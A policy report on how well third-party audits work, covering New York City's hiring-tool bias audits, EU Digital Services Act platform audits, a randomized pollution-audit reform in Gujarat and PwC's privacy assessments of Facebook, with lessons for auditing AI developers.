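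Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose that x applicants are of unknown group. A group's selection rate is lowest if all x belonged to it and the tool rejected every one of them, and highest if all x belonged to it and the tool selected every one. The true rate must therefore lie in this range:

selected / (known + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (known + x)

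Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose there were another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40/150, or 27%, if none of the 50 were selected, and as high as 90/150, or 60%, if all of them were. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.20. The auditor would report 0.80, but there could be severe bias against women or a modest advantage for them.

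This method changes one group at a time and holds the others fixed, so it gives a slightly narrow range. If some of the 50 were men, the men's rate would change too. Allowing for that, the full range is about 0.52 to 1.30.

Missing data matters most for small groups. In the department's other worked example, the 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants have a ratio of 0.85, but the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If race was unknown for all 250, the group's true ratio could be anything from 0.12 to 1.78.

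An auditor may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still include the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. Wright and colleagues found that employers omitted 20% of ratios under this exemption, mostly for Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish it because it leaves out some of the people the law is meant to protect. Their objection is reasonable, but a ratio based on a handful of people would be of little use to those applicants. They would probably gain more from ratios based on a large pooled sample, published next to the employer's own figures.

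When Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds to the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. To get this extreme figure, they assumed for each group in turn that every unknown applicant belonged to it, which can't be true of all groups at once. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would then be women. With the men's rate held at 50%, the women's ratio could still be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.04, because the tool could have selected any number of those 25.

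Both percentages show how many published ratios could be below 0.8, given what the reports leave out, and are not estimates of how many really are.

The milder assumption probably does not hold. Gerchick and colleagues reached that conclusion after reviewing research on demographic data in employment. The BNH.AI auditors wrote for IAPP that many employers are more likely to have demographic data for candidates who reached an interview or got the job. The applicants with unknown demographics are then mostly people the tool scored low. Leaving them out raises every group's selection rate and pushes the ratios towards 1. If the tool rejected all 50 unknown applicants in the example, and they divided between the sexes as the known rejects did (about 23 men and 27 women), the true ratio would be 0.77 instead of 0.80. If the employer knew the sex of everyone it advanced but of only a third of the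 people it rejected, the true ratio would be 0.73.

Employers can partly solve this problem without asking applicants anything new, because they know whether an applicant advanced even when they don't know the applicant's sex. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report results for the applicants of unknown sex and use them to narrow the bounds. Suppose 10 of the 50 advanced. The women's rate is lowest if the 40 who didn't advance were all women and the 10 who did were not. It is highest if the 10 who advanced were all women and the other 40 were not. Holding the men's rate at 50%, the women's ratio must now be between 0.57 and 0.91. That range is still wide, but it rules out the possibility that women advanced at a higher rate than men.

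Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some companies still infer applicants' race and sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit it. Random errors in these guesses make groups look more alike than they are. If the guesses are wrong about the sex of 20% of the applicants in the example, the apparent rates become 48% for men and 42% for women, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.88.

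One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is about half male. That assumption doesn't identify which applicants were women, so it can't be used to calculate their selection rate. Assigning the labels at random would produce a ratio of about 1 between men's and women's selection rates for any tool.

The gaps could get worse. The city takes its race and sex categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger US employers report the make-up of their workforce. In July 2026 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted 2-1 to propose abolishing the form (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). A separate proposal would end the commission's requirement to keep data for analysing hiring procedures by race and sex. Together, these changes could remove the main federal mandate to collect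 applicants' demographic data (National Law Review, 2026, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*). The commission was also preparing to withdraw the guidance behind the four-fifths rule. Auditors could still use New York's formula without that guidance, but they would need the applicants' data.

### What a correct audit would establish

Companies have drawn much stronger conclusions from these audits than the numbers support. Gerchick and colleagues quote one vendor's claim that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of that audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another vendor's dashboard showed every result in green, though all the results came from test data. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing,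 and the researchers found no published audit in which it had given a "fail".

Suppose instead that an auditor had complete and accurate records from the employer's own use of the tool, had enough applicants in each group and used the correct formula. The audit would then verify a statistic about the tool's outputs, either the rate at which it selected each group over a given period or the share of each group it scored above the median. That would be useful, because an employer couldn't truthfully claim a ratio of 0.95 if the ratio in the records was 0.6, and a low ratio in a large sample would be a good reason to investigate the tool.

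Even a perfect audit of a scoring tool might miss the disparity that matters most, because the required formula compares groups at the median score and few employers interview half of their applicants. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the formula gave women a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men and six are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.43, which the required calculation would not show. Auditors who have the scores can test other cut-offs, and some of the HireVue audits did report results at more than one.

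The audit also covers only one tool, while most applicants go through several stages of selection. If women advance at 0.85 times the men's rate in both a CV screen and an interview, each stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the combined ratio is 0.72, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

The audits do not cover age, disability or pregnancy. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had submitted more than 150 applications through Workday's website alleges that its AI discriminated against older applicants. A federal court conditionally certified a collective action on age discrimination in May 2025, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* (2026). Even a flawless audit under the city's law would contain no figures that could help either side with that claim. Disability discrimination would be hard to capture in a ratio anyway, because federal law also protects an individual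 whom an inaccessible test screens out, even if disabled applicants do well on average.

Finally, the audit doesn't check whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. Choosing applicants by lottery would produce ratios close to 1 without identifying who is qualified. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that equal selection rates don't show that real hiring tools judge qualifications accurately. A tool with a low ratio may also be lawful. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* (2026) explains that, under New York State's anti-discrimination law, an employer can defend a tool that has a disparate impact with specific evidence that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and that no less discriminatory practice would work. To assess that defence, an auditor would need evidence of how well the people the tool selected performed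 in the job, which Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to collect.

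## What have the EU's platform audits verified?

Auditors of the EU's largest online platforms have caught companies publishing wrong figures and mishandling complaints. They have established much less about harder questions, usually accepting the platform's own definitions, checking that it had a process for assessing risks without judging the result, and declining to vouch for its algorithms. Poor legal access can't be the main reason for these limits, because the auditors have far stronger rights to data than their counterparts in New York.

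### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services that about 10% of the EU's population, or 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission designates these services and supervises them itself. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), they include Meta's networks, Google, TikTok, the shopping sites Temu and Zalando, Booking.com and several pornography sites.

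Article 37 requires each service to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the service complies with dozens of duties, such as telling users why it removed their posts, and with any voluntary codes it has signed.

According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the Commission's delegated regulation requires a company to give its auditor access to its internal controls, risk analyses, algorithmic systems, testing environments, staff and premises, and to those of relevant subcontractors. The company may not interfere with how the auditor picks samples. The auditor must not have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result.

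The auditor gives each duty one of the EU's three grades, and a single negative grade makes the overall opinion negative. If the result isn't fully positive, the company has a month to write an implementation report on what it will do about the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it justifies the decision and explains how it will comply instead.

### The first round

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. The big accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm, audited Wikipedia.

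Zornetta's table of the results covers about 1,300 applicable duties across the 19 services. Auditors passed 81% outright and another 7% with reservations. They found non-compliance on 3% and reached no conclusion on 8%.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) puts the share of negative opinions in the same round much higher, at 11%. Zornetta and KPMG seem to classify the same findings differently. On the basic duty to publish a transparency report, Zornetta lists three services as non-compliant and three as partly compliant, while KPMG reports 31% negative, or six out of 19. So even with all the reports, it is hard to say how often the platforms failed.

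### Checking published figures

Platforms must publish transparency reports on how much content they removed, how they found it, how accurate their software is and who their moderators are. Before the Act, outsiders had no way to check such figures. An auditor can recalculate them from internal records, much as a New York auditor can recalculate an impact ratio.

Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the company's own data and got different numbers from the published ones. It also found errors in Booking.com's count of the government orders it had received about illegal products. EY found that Facebook and Instagram had left out restrictions on users' earnings. FTI found that X had published no error rates for its automated moderation. X also refused to discuss its moderators' qualifications and language skills live with FTI.

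Seven of the 19 services did not get a clean result on the basic transparency report. Any careful reader could have spotted some of these faults, but catching Zalando's required internal data.

A legal right to all relevant data doesn't help an auditor if the company never recorded how it got its figures. Deloitte reached no conclusion about LinkedIn's figures because the company had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced them, and Deloitte couldn't devise another way to check them.

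In Zornetta's table, auditors lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion on 57 duties, including 30 at Booking.com and 18 at Zalando. Deloitte audited 55 of the 57. Its clients may have kept unusually bad records, or Deloitte may have required more evidence than EY and KPMG did before reaching a conclusion.

Auditors also did not make some checks that needed no special access. Platforms must send the Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and these go into a public database. X's transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms of service, but none of X's statements in the database reported the use of automated means. FTI still passed X on its duty to submit the statements. Outside researchers had spotted the mismatch, and Zornetta found that few auditors compared the two sources systematically.

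### Whose definitions?

Many of the duties use words such as "timely", "frequently" and "without undue delay", which the Act doesn't define. Someone has to decide what these words mean before an auditor can test whether a platform has met those duties.

In most of the first reports, the platform interpreted the legal requirements it was audited against. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* describes how EY audited Facebook. EY copied the text of the law into the space for audit criteria and added "management's definition" where Meta had one. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called a Meta definition inadequate.

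Facebook, for example, defines a timely decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. That may well be reasonable, but an auditor who takes the 72 hours as given can only check whether Facebook met that limit. The same method would have passed Facebook if it had set a limit of 30 days and met it.

Some definitions are so narrow that a duty requires almost nothing of the platform. The Act bans platforms from showing profiling-based adverts to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Meta audits judged this by the age the user had stated, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 doesn't count as a minor.

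The accountants have a partial defence. The delegated regulation requires auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the company's benchmarks. The Commission left the criteria open even though large auditing firms had warned during its consultation that this would make reports hard to compare and could weaken auditors' independence.

Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires the auditor to assess compliance with the Act, so a platform's benchmark can provide a unit of measurement but can't determine what the law requires. This seems right, and a few auditors did interpret the law themselves. Deloitte decided that Zalando had not submitted its statements of reasons "without undue delay", since some reached the Commission's database weeks late. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions to judge whether they were in plain language.

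The practice had one useful side effect, which is that the reports made the definitions public, so campaigners and regulators can now argue about the numbers in them. Facebook, for example, starts to treat someone as "frequently" posting manifestly illegal content at seven infringements in a year, and the penalty is a 24-hour block in the affected country. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. YouTube's benchmark for sending statements to the database is four days, and EY found that YouTube had missed it for 14% of them.

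### Risk assessments

Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The delegated regulation requires auditors to judge whether a platform identified its risks diligently and whether its safeguards are effective.

Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They asked whether the platform had a documented process, had linked each risk to a safeguard, and had paperwork that broadly matched the law. At YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and thresholds behind each risk rating. Holznagel saw no sign that EY had questioned them or made its own estimate of the risks.

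Platforms must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after overlooking this step. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when such an assessment is due. They didn't identify any feature that should have been assessed, which would have required deciding what counts as a critical impact.

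Holznagel concedes that the delegated regulation's detailed instructions steer auditors towards procedure. Procedure is also easier to verify. But an auditor who checks only the risks the platform listed won't notice one it left out. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, X's users used Grok to undress people in photographs, and at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material.

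The platforms' paperwork has improved, and KPMG found that by the second round, in 2025, most had an established framework for assessing risks. But the campaign group Liberties compared the two years' risk reports and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. These findings are compatible because a company can document its process better without learning anything new about its risks.

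### Algorithms

The Act's most ambitious provisions concern recommender systems, the software that selects the posts and videos each user sees. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

EY explained that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and can carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel points out that this is a reason to examine the algorithms. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithmic systems only where they still have "reasonable doubts". But after years of whistleblowing, journalism and research on recommender systems, it is hard to see how an auditor could have no such doubts.

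The auditors paid some attention to algorithms. EY inspected code and documentation for YouTube's recommender and confirmed that the main parameters matched the ones YouTube had published. Solarova and colleagues compared how the auditors of four platforms tested compliance with three duties that depend on algorithms.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
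| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach | Couldn't confirm that the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no adverts based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorts minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without giving a figure | Accepted the user's stated age | Reached no conclusion on the wider duty to protect minors, so age checks went unexamined |
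| Keep sensitive data out of advert targeting | Confirmed that advertisers can't select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that make others responsible for the data | Tested that software blocks adverts containing banned keywords |

EY's before-and-after comparison at YouTube is the best test in the table, because EY examined what the system did. Most of the other tests only confirm that a control exists. A keyword filter, for example, can work perfectly while the advertising system still targets people by their health or politics through other signals, such as what they watch.

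KPMG, which audited TikTok, was the most candid of the auditors, and according to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok got worse results because of it. KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted it couldn't verify something, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones on evidence that was no better. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain stronger tests.

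One proposal is for auditors to create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. Earlier research on TikTok suggests why this would help. The platform explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with the phrase "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok offers explanations would have passed the feature.

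### No conclusion during an investigation

In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers of opinion on systemic risk. The Commission was investigating all four platforms. EY's audit of Facebook left out 14 provisions, including those on risk assessment, protection of minors and manipulative design.

They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The stated reason is that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if they pass a platform and the Commission then finds it in breach.

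Holznagel argues that these disclaimers have no legal basis. Article 37 contains no exception for duties under investigation. Confidentiality rules allow a company to redact the published report, but they don't excuse the auditor from doing the work. A lack of cooperation might have been an excuse, but EY stated that Meta had cooperated fully. No auditor argued that the audit would force the company to incriminate itself, and Holznagel thinks that defence would be weak for a company.

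The auditors' lack of access to the Commission's evidence is a real but limited problem. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the Commission presumes its evidence should stay confidential, so an auditor can't simply ask for it. But an auditor can never rule out that someone else holds contrary evidence, and an opinion covers only what the auditor was able to examine. An open investigation is also a warning sign. Holznagel reads the delegated regulation as treating such signs as grounds for extra testing, but the auditors did no testing on these duties.

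### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave its conclusions on X even though the Commission had opened proceedings against the company in December 2023, partly over systemic risk. FTI was the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on risk management.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data-related risks but never produced it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, without also considering whether leaving the posts up creates risks.

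X refused to carry out these recommendations. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law requires, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on the ten provisions under investigation, including those on which FTI had failed X, saying it didn't know the reasons or benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings. For another 14 provisions, X reported that nothing relevant had happened in the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures. These 14 include the duties to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content or submit unfounded reports, and it is hard to believe that no user of X did either in ten months.

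In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching three Articles, which covered its paid "verified" badges, its advert library and researchers' access to public data. All three were among the gaps in BDO's audit. The Commission had calculated that X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for verified status. An auditor with full access to X's records could presumably have calculated this too.

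| Duty | FTI, first round | BDO, second round | Commission's decision of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Negative | No conclusion | Not covered, investigation continued |
| Give researchers access to public data | Complied | No conclusion | Breach |
| Publish complete moderation figures | Negative | Positive or positive with comments | Not covered |

FTI was tougher than its competitors, but it wasn't always right. It passed X on researchers' access after reviewing the company's internal processes, but the Commission reached the opposite conclusion. The grades alone don't show whether X fixed its reports of moderation figures between the two audits or BDO was more lenient.

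BDO's overall opinion was "negative", and FTI's findings would also require a negative opinion. But BDO stated that its opinion was negative only because of the ten gaps and would otherwise have been "positive with comments". KPMG noted that similar gaps at Facebook and Instagram led the auditor to give no overall opinion.

Albert believes X picked an auditor it could expect to stay silent. The timing supports him, but no public evidence proves the motive, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. AliExpress, the only other service to switch after the first round, moved from KPMG to FTI and has received harsh findings since. Whatever its motive, X replaced a critical report with a mostly silent one without breaking any rule on choosing auditors.

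### The second and third rounds

KPMG's analysis covers 23 services in the second round of audits. KPMG audits several platforms itself, so it has an interest in showing that the system works, but it reports many failures. The most common failures concerned the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can contest the decision. Auditors gave 43% of services a negative opinion on this duty, up from 15% a year earlier. Negative opinions on telling users the outcome of their complaints rose from 15% to 24%. Negative opinions on the duty to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with officially recognised expertise, rose from zero to 23%.

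These findings are specific enough for a platform to act on and for a regulator to check a year later whether it did. KPMG cautions that there is still little evidence that the fixes last.

Across all duties, negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%, but it is unclear how much the platforms improved. KPMG, which calls the fall steady improvement, leaves out of its percentages the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. X went from nine negative findings, by Zornetta's count, to none, partly because BDO withheld its conclusions. Four services were also new to the audits.

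The overall opinion is now almost useless for comparing companies, since 19 of the 23 services received a negative one. Wikipedia was the only service with a perfect record in the first round, but in the second the same auditor gave it the highest share of negative opinions of any service. KPMG applied that auditor's broad opinions to every duty within an Article, which may exaggerate the change. Even so, such a large reversal suggests that at least one of the two audits was a poor measure of Wikipedia's compliance.

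Only part of the third round had been published by 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir reviewed it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Many auditors again declined to judge duties under investigation. KPMG did so for TikTok, where regulators in Dublin were running some of the investigations, and Deloitte left out seven areas at the clothing retailer Shein. The reports are also getting harder to compare over time, because Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram risk assessments, cutting their length by 45%, and several companies changed how they score risks.

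FTI still contradicts its clients. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", but FTI concluded that the company hadn't shown its safeguards against illegal and counterfeit goods to be effective enough. FTI also failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running, rejecting its argument that age checks across the site would push people towards less safe alternatives. Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks, and only a regulator, not an auditor, can force a company to change.

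### The Commission's response

The Commission has partly fixed the problem with definitions. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms now compare their measures with them. KPMG expects auditors to use the guidelines as their main benchmark for that duty. Platforms and auditors will then have less room to choose their own standard for protecting minors.

Albert found that the Commission had taken no formal position on the disclaimers by December 2025, and auditors were still issuing them a year later. The Commission did discuss transparency reports and the public database with platforms on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Two days later it asked for public comments on how the whole Act is working, and it aims to finish its evaluation by November 2027. The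 Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) lists complaint handling and codes of conduct among the topics, but not audits.

The EU's platform audits will soon apply to a frontier AI developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and its additional duties start at the end of December, according to Erkul Dayanc's *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (2026). Under this law, OpenAI will have to hire an auditor for ChatGPT every year, whatever the EU's separate AI Act requires. The auditor will have to assess how OpenAI handles risks to elections, children and users' mental health, but the Commission has not yet defined what counts as a pass for most of those duties.

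## What happens when companies choose and pay their auditors?

Auditors have a reason to be lenient with companies that choose and pay them. The best evidence that they act on it comes from factories in India, where auditors routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. Most of the false reports disappeared when researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. AI regulators could copy much of that reform, but the checks work only if a second person can repeat the auditor's measurements.

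### Why leniency pays

A company might not rehire an auditor who gives it a failing result. X, for example, replaced the firm that had criticised its risk management, though the criticism may not have been the reason. The EU and Illinois both ban audit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to please the client.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years, for a total of $1 million. If an honest but harsh report makes the client 40 percentage points more likely to leave, the auditor can expect to lose $400,000 by writing it. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make honesty more profitable. If the chance were 20%, a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough. Many auditors would be honest anyway, but a company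 that wants a lenient audit needs to find only one auditor willing to provide it.

Auditors also save money by doing less careful work, and readers can't easily tell when this happens, because a careless auditor can sign the same clean opinion as a thorough one.

Reputation, lawsuits and professional discipline all discourage auditors from going easy on the companies that pay them, but each works only under certain conditions. Reputation matters only if someone eventually finds out that an audit was wrong and the people who choose auditors then avoid the firm that did it. A company looking for an easy audit might hire that firm instead.

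To win a lawsuit against an auditor, someone must show that they relied on the report, that they lost something because of it and that the auditor was at fault. An investor who bought shares because of false accounts might be able to show all three. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has probably never read the audit, and so could not show that they relied on it.

Disciplining auditors requires a body that checks their work and can punish them. In June 2025 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and EY a total of $8.5 million over widespread misconduct in exams. The power to punish is of little use if nobody checks the auditors' work, as happened in India.

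### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and sends the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper: audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

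The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The rest kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

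1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

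Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% of the repeat readings were within it. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors seem to have invented numbers that were legal but not good enough to attract attention.

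Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' figures and the repeat readings shrank from 29 percentage points to about five, so false passes fell by roughly 80%. Better auditors don't explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations at the factories that hadn't hired them.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those factories' readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced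 benefits worth $7,300.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest report seems to have changed a factory's behaviour only if the factory had reason to fear the regulator's response.

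The reform also didn't get more factories audited. Each year, roughly 30% of the factories in both groups filed no report. Factories that didn't file usually claimed that the rules didn't cover them. Most of the New York employers that replied to Consumer Reports made the same claim.

The results nevertheless led the regulator to require random assignment and double-checking in new guidelines in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

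### What carries over to AI

A government copying the Gujarat reform can't safely adopt just one part of it, because Duflo and colleagues tested the parts as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another, because auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked it, and checks would have less effect if auditors still had to please the factory to get rehired. The accuracy bonus has some separate evidence behind it, since the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped just as it began, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

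A regulator could use random assignment and central payment for AI audits too, by charging developers a levy, paying auditors from it and assigning them at random from a list of qualified auditors. Setting the fee would be harder than in Gujarat, where about nine in ten of the factories made textiles and one price suited most of them. Changing auditors every year would also waste a lot of time, because each new auditor would have to learn how the developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

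Having someone other than the company pay the auditor may matter more for frontier AI than it did for factories. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of factories, so losing one client was rarely a disaster for an auditor. There are only a few frontier developers, and one of them could easily provide most of a small auditor's income. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

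The repeat readings are the hardest part to transfer. A second technician in Gujarat could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar answer. How close an AI audit can get to this depends on the claim:

- For an output statistic such as an impact ratio, checking is easier than for pollution. A second auditor with the same records and the same formula should get exactly the same number.
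- A capability test is repeatable if the developer keeps the tested version of the model and the first auditor records the prompts, tools and budget. The results will vary by chance, so the second auditor needs enough attempts to tell bad luck from a false report.
- For a process claim, a second auditor can reread the documents and interview the same staff. Two honest auditors could still disagree about whether a company "substantially complied" with its safety framework.
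- For a disposition, such as a tendency to deceive users, there is no agreed instrument. A second team that reused a bad test would confirm the first team's bad result, and a bonus for matching results would reward both of them.

Even in the last case, a repeat check could catch an auditor who never ran the tests, which seems to have been a common problem in Gujarat, but it couldn't show that the tests measured deception.

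### Facebook's privacy assessments

The closest precedent for audits of AI developers is probably the outside reviews of Facebook's privacy programme. In 2011 Facebook settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, by agreeing to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have an outside firm assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald, and the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

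PwC passed Facebook's privacy controls in 2013, 2015 and 2017. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), the redacted public copy of the first assessment, contains its opinion that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that they protected users' privacy. PwC repeated that opinion in the two later assessments.

The 2017 assessment covered the two years to February 2017. Late in 2015, Facebook learned that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, as MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK* (2018) pointed out. The breach affected 87 million people. The public learned how serious it was from the press in 2018, after PwC had given Facebook three clean opinions.

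The criteria explain much of this failure. PwC judged Facebook against "Company-specific criteria", which Facebook's management had written. Gray (2018) explains in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that Facebook and Google had both chosen a form of review that relies on management's own statements about its controls. She quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to confirming that a high-jumper has cleared a bar of his own design. Google's assessment had seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and staff working on it. PwC passed Google too, in 2012, the same year that the FTC, prompted by a newspaper report, took action against Google for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser.

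PwC did find one problem in its first assessment of Facebook. Facebook gave phone makers access to users' data, but PwC saw little evidence that Facebook checked whether they followed its rules. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) says Facebook responded by changing the control that PwC tested. The new control only required phone makers to agree to Facebook's data policy, and PwC found no exceptions when it tested this in the next two assessments. The public learned of the original warning only in 2018, when Facebook described it in a letter to a US senator.

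The assessments also left out parts of the business. In 2017 PwC excluded any company that Facebook had bought but still ran independently.

PwC's fourth assessment, in 2019, was very different. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC found that Facebook hadn't properly authorised the developers who built products on its platform and had no adequate procedure for dealing with misuse of data by outsiders. The Cambridge Analytica affair had exposed these weaknesses. PwC couldn't complete the assessment, but said it would have given a negative opinion if it had. The next month the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion.

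By then the FTC had been publicly investigating Facebook for more than a year. PwC may have had better evidence than before, but it also knew that a regulator was examining the same controls. There was some evidence of the same effect in Gujarat, where auditors who had recently had their work rechecked became more accurate even at factories under the old rules.

None of this proves that PwC went easy on Facebook to keep its business. An auditor chosen and paid by the FTC would probably have passed Facebook too, if it had used the criteria that Facebook wrote. But when a company controls both the criteria and the auditor's future income, either could get it a good result, and an outsider can't easily tell which one did.

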